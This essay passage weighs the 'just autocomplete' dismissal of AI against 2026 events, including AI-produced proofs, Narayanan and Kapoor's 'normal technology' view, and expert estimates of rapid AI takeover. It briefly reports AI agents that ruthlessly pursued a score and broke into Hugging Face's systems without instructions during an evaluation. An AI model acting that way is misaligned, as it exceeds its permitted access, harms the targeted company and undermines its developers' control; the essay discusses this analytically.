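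If people can't infer from a model's mechanism that it is safe, they can't infer that it is dangerous either. Training that rewards a model for high scores doesn't guarantee that the finished model will want high scores above all else and seize whatever it needs to get them. People who argue that it does are also inferring a network's behaviour from the rule that trained it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet many choose not to have children. Some agents do pursue a score ruthlessly, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but investigators learned this by examining what the agents did.

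"More is different" gives no reason to expect bad surprises more than good ones. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt was a surprise that people found useful. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, writes in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that he had been very wrong about the potential of language models five years earlier and might be wrong again. His earlier mistake was to expect too little. Someone who learns that their forecasts are unreliable should consider a wider range of outcomes, including disappointing ones.

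A developer who gives up the claim that a model is "just autocomplete" has no grounds for saying it will be dangerous, but does have a good reason to test it before release. An engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge will hold has the same reason to test it before sending a lorry across.

### What the results of autumn 2026 settle

Watching what a system does can settle claims about its ability. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had produced. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, when the variables have many possible values, no fast method can distinguish puzzles in which some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the rules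 from those in which no choice satisfies more than 1 percent, unless a large family of other hard problems also has fast solutions.

The result matters well beyond puzzles. Suppose someone wants to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many linked pairs as possible are split between them. A method from the 1990s always splits at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best possible division. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as solving that whole family of problems.

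The proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She found the paper "horribly written", with often irrelevant citations, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness".

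Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how closely a simple formula can estimate the number of primes. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The original hypothesis implies that, as one counts higher, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number reached. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean. Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. Aaronson meant "stochastic parrots" as a joke, and added a note for readers who thought he was insulting the models.

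These proofs refute the claim that a system built on next-token prediction can't produce long, correct and original arguments. A critic might reply that the systems are more than next-token predictors, since developers also train them with reinforcement learning and let them check their work. In that case, the dismissal still fails, because its first premise, that AI is just next-token prediction, is false of the systems that people now worry about.

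These proofs don't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. Lean checks whether symbols follow from other symbols according to rules, so a formal proof is an ideal case of what Bender and her colleagues call manipulating linguistic form. Anyone who takes that view must accept that manipulating form can solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. The systems' lack of understanding would then be little comfort to someone worried about what they can do. The proofs also leave open whether AI is conscious and how reliable it is on work that no computer can check. Aaronson notes that, as of 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, while several without one had.

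A theorem is also poor evidence of danger. The hacking incidents are more relevant because AI agents broke into a real company's systems without instructions to do so. That refutes the claim that autocomplete could never do such a thing, but it doesn't show that an AI could defeat a determined effort to stop it.

Observation can establish an ability much more easily than it can rule one out. A single proof is enough to show that a system can prove theorems. But 300 harmless test runs don't show that a model is harmless, because one that misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs would still have a 74 percent chance of passing them all. At a million runs a day, that model would misbehave about 1,000 times daily. Tests of current models also can't directly show what future models will do.

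### Scepticism that doesn't depend on "just"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, doubt the more extreme forecasts without denying what the systems can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal", and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Much of their case concerns how long adoption takes. After a method works in a laboratory, companies still have to build products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings.

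They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. A mediocre model that controls a bank's payments has far more power than a brilliant one whose only output is text that an engineer reviews.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. It also warns that readers who accepted the normal-technology view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood that view. The argument is about adoption, so it doesn't depend on the models being weak.

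The 2026 incidents test this position. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection. But they could do damage only because they had gained access to the internet, which fits the emphasis on power. Kapoor and Narayanan present their response as a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and the AI safety community, which has largely treated the incidents as a crisis in getting models to do what their developers intend.

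Narayanan now attaches an explicit condition to the view. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended it as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems start building better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The likelihood of such a discontinuity has become a central disagreement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil estimated about a 20 percent chance that a rapid cycle of AI improvement will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Two weeks earlier, Paul Christiano had told Patel that, on the current trajectory, there was a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the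 government within a year. These estimates are judgments about the pace of progress, and people can revise them as that pace changes.

Narayanan has also named results that would count against his view. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he said one would be significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks, where training data is harder to collect. The 2026 proofs don't clearly meet that test, because a computer can check a proof, much as it can score a game.
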